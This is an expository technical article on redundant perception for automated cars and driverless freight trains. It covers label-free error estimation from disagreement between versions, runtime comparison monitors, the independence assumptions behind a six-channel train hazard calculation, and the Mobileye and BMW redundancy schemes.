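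A more promising B is a short program that stops a slow vehicle whenever a range sensor measures a solid object within its braking distance. Engineers could verify the program thoroughly, but the claim of perfection must also cover the sensor's design. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and there is a 10% chance that the range check is imperfect, the bound is one in 10,000 plus $C$. If the vehicle also operates in fog known to blind the range sensor, B is certainly imperfect, and the bound returns to the network's miss rate of one in 1,000.

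## Using disagreement to find errors without labels

When two versions give different answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, and nobody has to label the input to see this. A vehicle can treat disagreement as a warning while it drives, and engineers can count disagreements in recorded data to estimate how often the versions fail.

Take again the pair of versions in which A fails on 2% of inputs, B on 3%, and both on 1.2%. In a yes/no task, such as deciding whether someone is in the car's path, two wrong answers are always the same answer. The versions then disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2.6% of inputs. On the 1.2% where both are wrong, they agree, and no alarm sounds. (With more than two possible answers, the versions may also be wrong in different ways, so they disagree on between 2.6% and 3.8% of inputs.)

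Out of 10,000 inputs, flagging every disagreement between A and B catches 80 of A's 200 errors. It also flags 180 inputs where A was right and B was wrong, so if B is used only to check A, 69% of the flags are false alarms. When A and B agree, their answer is still wrong about 1.2% of the time, compared with 2% for A alone.

Comparison works better when the versions share fewer errors. Comparing the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested would have revealed 72% of the camera's misses within 10 metres, but only 24% of those beyond 50 metres.

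### Comparing outputs in a moving vehicle

A runtime monitor is a program that checks other software while it operates. To compare two lists of detected objects, it first has to match their entries, usually by class, position and size. It needs tolerances because two measurements never agree exactly. Suppose a camera network's distance estimates are off by up to 10%, which is 4 metres for a car 40 metres away. A fixed tolerance of 2 metres would cause false alarms about cars that are in both lists. A tolerance of 4 metres avoids this, but it could also match a pedestrian in one list with a different pedestrian, 4 metres further away, in the other.

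The monitor can also wait to see whether a disagreement lasts. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on validating vehicle perception, describes the same idea for detections. If an object must appear in several successive measurements before the system accepts it, only errors that last at least that long can become dangerous.

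How much it helps to wait for three disagreements in a row depends on how disagreements are spread over time. At ten frames per second, a disagreement rate of 2.6% means 936 frames per hour. If these were scattered at random, three in a row would occur about 0.6 times per hour. If they came in runs of ten, there would be about 94 runs per hour, and requiring three in a row would not remove any of them. Runs seem more likely, because a pedestrian who is half hidden in one frame is usually half hidden in the next.

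Waiting also leaves less time to brake. In a case study in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), the software loses track of a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

When the versions disagree, the vehicle has to respond without knowing which is right. Slowing down is usually the mildest response, and it makes a later stop much shorter. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second but only 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Handing over requires a driver who is ready to take control, and stopping can be dangerous on a motorway. A sensible monitor might therefore slow the car at the first disagreement about an object in its path and stop it only if the disagreement persists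 as the car gets closer.

### The dependability cage

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison monitor built at the Technical University of Clausthal in Germany. The monitor is part of a "dependability cage", software that monitors an automated vehicle and is meant to trigger a safe reaction when something goes wrong. The study did not test the cage's second monitor, which checks whether the current situation resembles those considered during development.

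The comparison monitor first calculates a region of interest around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and other data. It discards all objects outside this region, then compares the class, distance, width and height of each object in the camera list with those in the lidar list. Two objects match if every difference is below a threshold set through a hazard analysis. Because the two sensors work at different rates, the monitor raises an alarm only if an object is still unmatched after a time limit.

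Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car, with a wooden figure as the pedestrian. The car and all the objects stood still.

| Scene | Detected by | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian outside the region of interest | Lidar only | Consistent |
| Pedestrian inside the region | Lidar only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | Both | Consistent |

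All three results were as intended, which shows that the comparison logic works in simple cases. But three static scenes aren't enough to estimate the rate of missed errors or false alarms. Aslam and colleagues left moving obstacles and the vehicle's reaction to an alarm for future work.

If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that they are consistent. This is correct on an empty road, but the monitor gives the same result when both detectors miss a pedestrian. Aslam and colleagues cite a fatal crash in 2016 in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver recognised a lorry with white sides against a bright sky. Comparing what the two had seen would not have raised an alarm.

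The model car's two channels were also not fully separate. Both used the same kind of detection network, YOLO Nano, and took distances from the same lidar camera. If that camera measured a distance wrongly, both lists would contain the same error.

### What false alarms cost

Some newer monitors do without a second version. Salvi and colleagues trained one to predict from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality whether a detector would miss something. It uses fuzzy rules, which assign an image to typical conditions by degree instead of with sharp limits. They compared it with other monitors on driving photographs. The table shows how the monitors dealt with the most dangerous errors, missed cars directly ahead, as shares of all images:

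| Monitor | Dangerous errors caught | Dangerous errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The neural network caught most of the dangerous errors but raised about 160 false alarms for each error it caught. The fuzzy monitor raised far fewer alarms but caught none of the errors. The errors caught and missed should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, so small differences in the table mean little. Salvi and colleagues note that false alarms can cause frequent requests for the driver to take over. A driver who gets many needless requests may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

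Comparing two real systems can also produce many alarms. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied lane keeping in 13 car models from three manufacturers. These cars show the driver whether they currently detect the lane markings. Yang and colleagues compared this status, second by second, with the confidence of a separate camera system on the windscreen. Their figures imply that the two disagreed about a fifth of the time, so an alarm that sounded whenever they disagreed would be on for about 12 minutes per hour. The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, and ordinary trips would probably produce fewer disagreements.

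Limiting the alarm to the most worrying cases would help. For about 48 seconds per hour, the car reported detecting the lane while the separate camera had low confidence and the driver was not actively steering. After those seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more than when both systems detected the lane, adjusted for speed, curves and car model. Some of this extra variation may be measurement error, because the position was measured by the separate camera, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low.

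### Error rates from recorded data

Engineers can use disagreements in recorded data, where nobody has to react to each one, to estimate how often each version is wrong. Two versions are not enough. A disagreement rate of 2.6% could mean an average error rate of 1.3% if the versions never make the same error, 2.5% if they make the same error on 1.2% of inputs, or 10% if they do so on 8.7%.

Three versions are enough if their errors are independent. In a yes/no task, give each version a score of +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. The product of two versions' scores is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is $1 - 2d_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the rate at which versions $i$ and $j$ disagree. If their errors are independent, this average equals $(1-2p_i)(1-2p_j)$. Combining the three pairs gives

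$$1 - 2p_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(1-2d_{12})(1-2d_{13})}{1-2d_{23}}},$$

provided that each version is right more than half the time. The right-hand side contains only disagreement rates, which need no labels.

Suppose a third version, C, is wrong on 3% of inputs. If all errors were independent, A would disagree with each of the others on 4.88% of inputs, B and C would disagree on 5.82%, and the formula would correctly return 2% for A. Suppose instead that A and each of the others are both wrong on 1.2% of inputs, while B and C are both wrong on 1.8%. The disagreement rates fall to 2.6% for A and B, 2.6% for A and C, and 2.4% for B and C, and the formula returns 1.4% for A and 1.2% for B and C. All three estimates are too low, and A appears to be the least accurate version when it is the most accurate, because B and C often make the same mistakes.

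Berk and colleagues use a more detailed model for vehicle sensors, which separates missed detections from false alarms. At each moment, some defined area near the car either contains an object or does not, and each sensor either reports one or does not. Let $\pi$ be the share of moments with an object, $s_i$ the probability that sensor $i$ reports an object that is there, and $f_i$ the probability that it reports one that is not. If the sensors' errors are independent once the truth is given, a pattern of reports $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each 0 or 1, has probability

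$$\pi \prod_i s_i^{y_i}(1-s_i)^{1-y_i} + (1-\pi)\prod_i f_i^{y_i}(1-f_i)^{1-y_i}.$$

The engineer counts how often each pattern occurs and looks for the values that best explain the counts. Three sensors produce eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven of the frequencies are independent. There are also seven unknowns, so no data is left to estimate how strongly the errors depend on one another. With five sensors, there are 31 independent frequencies and 11 unknowns. The extra frequencies can be used to estimate dependence, but the engineer still has to choose a formula for it.

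The method in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) found the correct error rates in artificial data when its model of dependence was adequate. The method is attractive because ordinary cars with human drivers could collect the data without special reference sensors. According to Berk and colleagues, the main difficulty is checking the model of dependence without knowing the truth.

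*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on real data from five sensors with overlapping views and compared the estimates with results based on a high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. This accuracy is probably enough to detect a sensor that fails a hundred times as often as expected, but not to show that a system narrowly meets its safety target.

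The data also need careful preparation. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels*, track the objects over time, group those from different sensors, and then convert the groups into yes/no reports. A mistake in the grouping can look like a sensor error.

Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of model to three signals: the lane status on the dashboard, the separate camera's confidence, and hard steering by the driver. The model estimated that the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of seconds and that the status reported only 47% of these. This estimate assumed that the signals' errors were independent. Three signals weren't enough to estimate how often the status and the camera were wrong together, so they tried several levels of dependence. The 47% fell to between 39% and 45%, and the estimate for Honda fell from 79% to as low as 58%,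 so assuming independence had probably made the status look better than it was.

This check may have missed another dependence. The separate camera was often unsure in sharp turns, where drivers steer hard whether or not the markings are visible. The model may therefore have treated some turns as poor visibility. This probably did not change the main result much, because the status also reported only 45% of the seconds in which the camera's confidence was low, and that figure was calculated without a model.

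### Two training runs of one network

Two versions can be enough if they come from the same training recipe. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random details, such as their starting weights, and compared their answers on unlabelled images. The rate of disagreement was close to the error rate. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were:

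| Difference between the two runs | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

It is surprising that disagreement matches error, because two networks that each have an error rate of 34% could disagree on anything from none of the images to 68% of them. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the runs taken together are well calibrated. Good calibration means, for example, that of the images that 70% of runs label "cat", 70% show cats.

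The proof is short for two labels. Consider all images that a share $q$ of runs assign to the first label. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the runs are calibrated, a share $q$ of these images truly have the first label, and a random run gets them wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ have the second label, and a random run gets them wrong with probability $q$. The total error is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is also $2q(1-q)$.

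In a yes/no task, two runs that are each wrong with probability $p$, and both wrong with probability $p_{12}$, disagree with probability $2(p - p_{12})$. This equals $p$ only if $p_{12} = p/2, so each run shares half of its errors with the other. The disagreement rate can therefore match the error rate while half of each run's errors cause no disagreement. Versions A and B come close to this, with an average error of 2.5%, a disagreement rate of 2.6%, and shared errors on 1.2% of inputs. If they shared errors on 1.8% of inputs and were no more accurate, they would disagree on only 1.4%.

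### When conditions change

Engineers would most like to estimate error without labels when a vehicle enters new conditions, because they have no labelled data for those conditions yet. Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of change with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training networks on one style and testing them on the others. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement stayed close to the error rate in most cases. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

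Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The theorem requires the networks to be calibrated in the new conditions, and checking this takes labels, which the engineer could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration is usually a safe assumption when conditions stay the same. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks on familiar images and on a set that included images from another source. Calibration worsened as disagreement increased on both sets, and it was worse overall on the second. Error still rose almost in proportion to disagreement, so rising disagreement remains a useful warning even when it does not give the exact error rate.

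The earlier example of day and night images shows how far off an estimate can be. If the task has only two possible answers, A and B disagree on 1.8% of the daytime images, with an average error rate of 1%. At night, they disagree on 10%, with an average error rate of 16%. An engineer who assumed that the daytime ratio of error to disagreement also held at night would estimate an error rate of 5.6%, about a third of the true rate. The estimate is too low because shared errors rise much faster than disagreement at night.

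The engineer can look for the hidden errors by labeling a random sample of the inputs on which the versions agree. A and B agree on 9,740 of the 10,000 images, and both are wrong on 120 of those. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 joint errors, enough to estimate that the joint error rate among images where A and B agree is between roughly 0.6% and 2.1%. The engineer would need a new sample for each condition in which the versions might share more errors, such as night, rain or a new city.

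## A worked safety calculation for driverless freight trains

A driverless freight train needs software to detect obstacles such as fallen trees, people, and cars stuck on level crossings. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how often such software would miss an obstacle using six camera channels. The calculated hazard rate is almost 300 times lower than the limit they set, and they call the function "already certifiable today", even with cameras alone. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

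### The hazard and the target

The trains would run at grade of automation 4 (GoA 4), with no staff on board. Some metros have run this way for decades, but on closed tracks, often with doors along the platform edge. On an open line, the signalling system keeps other trains away, so obstacle detection only has to find things that should not be there.

The hazard is that the system fails to report an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues allow this to happen at most once in ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Railway engineers associate this rate with safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3), the second strictest of four levels. The argument against requiring the strictest level is that a freight train endangers fewer people in a collision than a passenger train does.

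A longer follow-up report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), adds that this argument may fail for trains carrying dangerous goods, which would still need a driver. The target is not official, because the European rail standards did not yet cover driverless trains.

### From one channel to six

The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing without machine learning. Alternatively, both channels can use neural networks, trained differently. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both report one but at different distances, the module reports the shorter distance. If the channels' outputs conflict for long, it also signals a fault.

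Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They considered a miss rate below 2% unachievable at the time. If the two channels fail independently, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, of obstacles.

The train carries three such modules and continues only if all three report a clear track. It therefore hits an obstacle unawares only if all six channels miss it, so this is the "any version" rule applied to six versions. With two demands a day, the hazard rate is

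$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}.$$

| | Obstacles missed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 0.0000004% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Target | 0.00012% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, which does not match its inputs. Peleska and colleagues corrected this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The smaller figure may come from the paper's computer model, in which a demand is either an obstacle or a degraded image, such as one taken in dense fog. If half the demands were degraded images and the module recognised nearly all of them, its failure rate would be about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The error does not affect the result for three modules, which is calculated from 0.0016.

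The model also includes faults in the sensors, the wiring and the voter inside each module, but these hardly change the module's failure rate. The formula for three modules leaves out the final voter. If that voter failed dangerously once in a billion hours, the total would rise to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, still well below the target.

If the channels failed independently, the system would meet the target even with each channel missing 10% of obstacles. It would have 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

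This rule causes more false alarms because any one of the six channels can stop the train. Peleska and colleagues use ten processing cycles per second as an example. At that rate, if each channel raised a false alarm on one image in a million, and no two did so at the same time, the train would make a needless emergency stop about every five hours. They regard false alarms as a problem only for availability. However, *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals.

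### Measuring the error of one channel

Gleirscher and colleagues propose estimating a channel's error with a method based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many coupons a collector has to draw to get at least one of every type. They reject the alternative of showing the channel many pictures of obstacles and counting the misses, because measuring very small error rates this way would take too many pictures.

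The "types" here are groups of images that the network recognises as obstacles. Two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing on the way. If there are $\ell$ groups and group $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$, the expected number of images needed to see every group is

$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(1 - e^{-p_i x}\right)\right) dx.$$

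The engineer then supposes that there is one more group, with probability $p_u$, of obstacles that the network misses. Testing continues until at least one image from this group would very probably have appeared if it existed. If none has, the engineer concludes that no such group exists.

This does not seem to save any test images, since ruling out a group with probability $p_u$ at 95% confidence still takes about $3/p_u$ images, as in the rule of three. The method may still help engineers see which kinds of obstacle their tests covered. For an error rate as high as 4%, plain counting works well, since 5,000 independent images are enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point.

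Both methods need many obstacle images, which are hard to find for railways. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) published *RailGoerl24*, a new data set from a rail test centre, because public railway data was still insufficient and far behind what exists for roads.

### Testing independence by comparing pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues propose showing that the two channels in a module fail independently by comparing the parts of the image that each channel used. For every test image, an existing algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, giving one black-and-white mask per channel. A chi-squared test then checks whether the masks are statistically independent by comparing how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur by chance. If the masks are not independent, the engineers retrain the network on other data or change its layers.

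In Peleska and colleagues' example, one channel might recognise a vehicle on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grill. Because the two channels reach the same answer for different reasons, the researchers conclude that the probability of a joint error is the product of the two error probabilities.

That conclusion does not follow. At night, the wheels and the grill may both be too dark to see, and both channels then miss the vehicle. Channels that recognize a vehicle by different features can therefore still fail for the same reason. If two masks are independent, results calculated separately from each mask alone are independent too. But whether a channel's answer is wrong also depends on what was really on the track.

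The test could also reject a good pair of channels. Both masks should mark pixels where a vehicle appears, so they vary together as its position changes between images, even if the channels' errors are unrelated. Peleska and colleagues separately require evidence that a network's correct answers come from the part of the image that shows the obstacle. Two channels that meet this requirement will tend to fail the independence test.

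A chi-squared test on whole masks is also impractical, because even a coarse mask of 10 by 10 squares has $2^{100}$ possible patterns. The engineers would have to simplify the masks first, and the result could depend on how they did it.

Counting shared errors directly would be easier, since both channels process the same test images. On 10,000 obstacle images, independent channels with 4% error would both miss about 16. With a failure correlation of 0.16, the value for camera and lidar detectors within 10 metres, they would both miss about 77. A test of this size can easily distinguish these two cases.

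### How many shared failures the target allows

Independence between the modules matters even more than independence within them. Gleirscher and colleagues assume it on the grounds that engineers will train the modules differently and give them different image-recognition software. Suppose instead that a share β of each module's failures is common to all three, as in the beta-factor model. The hazard rate is then

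$$\frac{2}{24}\Big(0.0016\,\beta + \big(0.0016\,(1-\beta)\big)^3\Big).$$

| Share of module failures common to all three | Dangerous failures per hour | Relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 times |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.14 times |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 133 times |

The system exceeds its target hazard rate if more than about 0.075% of module failures, or one in 1,300, are common to all three modules. If 1% were common to all three, the hazard rate would be three times the target even if every channel were improved to miss only 2% of obstacles.

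The design tolerates much more dependence inside a module. If the three modules failed independently, the failure correlation between the two channels in each could be as high as 0.23. But independence between modules seems implausible in practice, because all six channels are cameras looking down the same track, and many of the same obstacles will be hard for them to detect.

For example, suppose that 5% of obstacles are hard to see, and that each channel misses half of these and about 1.6% of the rest. Each channel still misses 4% of obstacles overall. Even if the channels fail independently on any given obstacle, all six miss about one obstacle in 1,300. The hazard rate is then 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 650 times the target.

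Checking the modules in pairs would not be enough either, because three modules can be independent in every pair and still fail together more often than the product of their three failure probabilities. In the worst case, whenever two modules miss an obstacle, the third misses it too, so all three miss it with probability 0.0016². The hazard rate would then be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, twice the target.

The target allows the whole system to miss one obstacle in about 830,000. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the system meets this target, engineers would need about 2.5 million independent encounters with obstacles without a joint miss.

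### Fog and snow

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that bad weather can affect both channels of a module at once, but they treat it as a shared cause that the cameras can detect. In fog, successive images look identical and show no recognisable shapes, while in heavy snow or a sandstorm they look like white noise. The researchers expect at least one of the two channels to detect the problem and report a fault, which triggers an emergency stop. They therefore assume independence only for the remaining time, when the cameras have a usable view.

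This seems reasonable for dense fog but not for mist. A freight train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 800 metres to stop from 120 km/h. In mist with 400 metres of visibility, the nearby rails and masts are still clear and keep changing as the train moves, so the images don't look like fog. Yet none of the six cameras can show an obstacle early enough. The train would have to slow to about 85 km/h to be able to stop within 400 metres. The design has a mode for slower running, which engineers could link to a measurement of visibility.

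Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to lower the hazard rate further, but present them as optional. Peleska and colleagues are less consistent. They write in their discussion of the design that no available technology is precise and reliable enough to detect obstacles on its own and that several must be combined, but in their calculation cameras alone are enough.

### The case for certification

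*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) had already argued that a design of this kind could be certified. The main reason is that it confines machine learning largely to perception. The part that decides when to brake follows fixed rules, so engineers can verify it like existing train protection systems. The signalling system also sends a train only onto permitted track, so, unlike a car, the train can't enter surroundings that nobody planned for. Finally, the train can stop if its perception system is uncertain.

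They limit the claim to slower trains because they knew of no obstacle detection that worked reliably above 120 km/h. They consider a convincing safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible.

The European rail standards are the main barrier. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, EN 50129, the standard for safety-related electronics in railway signalling, accepts redundancy as a way to make a design fail-safe against random hardware faults only. For software, the standards rely on a development process strict enough that engineers can neglect any remaining faults. This approach doesn't work for a trained network, which still misses some obstacles however carefully engineers develop it. Haxthausen and colleagues cite a stricter reading, under which the standards forbid AI in any function above SIL 1.

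Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets a safety case include failures caused by imperfect learning. This avoids the formal restriction but provides no evidence that the six channels fail independently. They still use a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the system need not detect simultaneous faults in all three modules. The rule depends on each module's failure rate being low, but most of those failures are learned mistakes, so the restriction to random hardware faults seems to apply.

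*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) discusses a similar train-perception design based on statistical independence and describes full certification under UL 4600 as "currently out of reach".

### Rail projects and standards since 2025

The European standards have changed little on this point. Thomas and Conrad report that EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, a survey from October 2026, finds that railways still have no standardised way to certify deep learning.

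Engineers still disagree about the safety target. Thomas and Conrad cite risk analyses that assign automated driving functions levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn, which developed a safety case for a driverless regional train, considers failure on 1% of demands acceptable. With two demands a day, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, over 8,000 times the rate in the freight-train calculation.

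How much independence the engineers have to prove depends on the target. A single module with two channels would meet the 1% target if the correlation between the channels' failures was below about 0.22. Showing with 95% confidence that it met this target would take about 300 encounters without a miss, instead of 2.5 million.

One argument for a weaker target is that human drivers do not do very well either. Thomas and Conrad cite a study of accidents in which drivers could have avoided only 30% of collisions, even in good visibility. That figure is not directly comparable with a detector's miss rate, because a train often can't stop in time even if the driver sees the obstacle at once.

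Even with a weaker target, unusual obstacles remain a problem. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), Zeller and Schnitzer, two Siemens engineers, describe how the safe.trAIn project listed the known weaknesses of machine learning and looked for evidence that each was under control. The project could not show this for rare "corner cases", differences between synthetic and real training data, the network's uncertainty, or changes in the data during operation. Corner cases can also make redundancy less effective, because separate training sets often share the same gaps.

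Thomas and Conrad still expect redundancy to be part of the solution, because a single learned component reaches only a low level of safety integrity. They suggest combining learned and conventional components, taking a vote across the outputs of dissimilar networks, and checking results against maps and position data.

Recent projects also use sensors other than cameras. *D38.4* (2026), a report from the European rail research partnership Europe's Rail, describes 49 autonomous GoA 4 runs on the Dutch line between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train used stereo cameras and lidar, and staff in Utrecht could take over by remote control. The runs tested whether the whole system worked on a real line, but they are far too few to establish a hazard rate. Even if each run had lasted an hour without a dangerous failure, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that such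 failures occur less than once in about 16 hours.

In *Impact and Overrun Detection in Automated Rail Transport*, the German rail initiative Digitale Schiene Deutschland considers obstacle detection insufficient on its own and wants driverless trains to have a further system that detects when they have hit or run over something. Cameras, radar and lidar cannot do this reliably. The system could stop the train and call for help after all the other channels had missed the obstacle, though it would not prevent the collision.

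## Redundant perception in road vehicles and what standards ask

A freight train may need its obstacle detection only a few times a day, while a car in a city has to detect people and vehicles almost constantly. How much the car depends on redundancy varies with its level of automation, on a scale defined by the engineering association SAE. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when asked. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within stated conditions. If a Level 2 car misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, but in a Level 4 car only another part of the system can correct the miss.

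### Mobileye's camera and radar-lidar channels

In many cars, cameras, radar and lidar each supply part of a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye instead builds one channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel has to detect everything relevant and build a complete model by itself. The system relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the radar-lidar channel to make failures rarer.

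There is also some diversity within the channels. For example, the camera channel recognises vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation between several cameras.

The second channel can't replace the first for every part of the task. Radar and lidar do not measure the colour of a traffic light, so the radar-lidar channel needs another source of information to tell red from green. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "incomplete redundancy" in its analysis of sensors whose data overlap only partly.

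Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' separate probabilities. This holds only if the car reacts when either channel reports an object and the channels fail independently. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks, "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" Two such phones have mostly different software faults, but their failures are not fully independent, because both lose their signal in the same tunnel.

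Mobileye also multiplies the channels' failure rates to estimate how much test data it needs. It estimates hundreds of millions of hours for a system that fuses its sensors early, and tens of thousands for each separate channel. These figures are consistent with Weast's calculation, in which two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together once in 100 million. As with the test-data calculation for camera frames, even a weak correlation between the channels' failures removes most of the reduction in test data.

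Mobileye's public evidence that its channels are independent is mainly that they use physically different sensors and were developed separately. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two test fleets, one driving only with cameras and the other only with radar and lidar. This is good evidence that each channel can do the task alone, but it can't show how often the channels fail together, because the fleets meet different pedestrians. To show that, Mobileye would have to run both channels on the same drives and publish the cases that both missed.

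The channels share the road and the weather, and Mobileye also checks both models against the same formal rules for safe distances. A wrong assumption in those rules, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, would affect both. If both channels use the same map, an outdated map could give both the wrong lane position after roadworks.

Shashua adds that the car can continue safely if one channel fails, whereas a car with early fusion must stop at once. However, a car that continues on one channel fails as often as that channel does, for example once in 10,000 hours, until someone repairs the other.

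### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

If two perception channels disagree about whether an object is there, the car can take the more cautious answer. This is harder for outputs such as the course of a lane, because two slightly different answers may both be acceptable and neither is obviously the cautious one. A majority vote among three channels would also need a rule for when two answers count as the same.

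Mobileye's 2024 paper on safety architecture extends majority voting to such outputs with a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary produces an answer, and the Guardian checks only whether that answer is acceptable. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the answer the Fallback has computed separately.

A single failure does not lead to a wrong result. If the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer and the Fallback takes over. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good answer, the Fallback still supplies another good one. If only the Fallback is wrong, the car doesn't use it. With failure probabilities $p_P$, $p_G$ and $p_F$ and independent failures, the scheme fails with probability

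$$p_P p_G + p_P p_F + p_G p_F - 2\,p_P p_G p_F,$$

which is also the formula for a majority vote among three. If each part fails 1% of the time, the result is about 0.03%.

The most troublesome dependence is between the Primary and the Guardian. If both use the same camera image, and the Guardian therefore accepts 30% of the Primary's wrong answers instead of 1%, the scheme fails about 0.31% of the time, ten times as often, however good the Fallback is. An engineer should therefore test the Guardian on the Primary's actual errors, since its average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it catches them.

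Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require the whole system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to avoid unreasonable risks. The second requirement matters for shared failures because a car could fail less often than the average human driver and still miss nearly every pedestrian in one type of clothing.

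### BMW's vote among three sensors

BMW's first Level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the safety work behind it using a simplified design with three channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar. Each channel tracks objects with its own neural network, trained on separately collected data, and requests emergency braking if an object is too close. The car brakes if at least two channels request it.

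In one of their examples, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. After a small correction for the limited sample, the estimated miss probabilities are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the failures are independent, the vote misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence and later drop that assumption. If the worst sensor also missed a tenth of the pedestrians that the second-worst one misses, the vote would miss about 20 in 100,000, nearly twenty times as many as under independence.

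They also give a reason to expect such dependence. Radar and lidar software sometimes has difficulty separating a stationary object from the background, so both channels may miss the same stopped car. Under the two-of-three rule, the camera channel cannot then trigger braking alone. In Mobileye's arrangement, radar and lidar belong to one channel, and the camera channel can still report the car, but a false alarm from the camera channel can also cause braking. The best way to group the sensors therefore depends on which of them tend to fail together.

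Werling and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, so the examples do not reveal how often BMW's own channels fail together.

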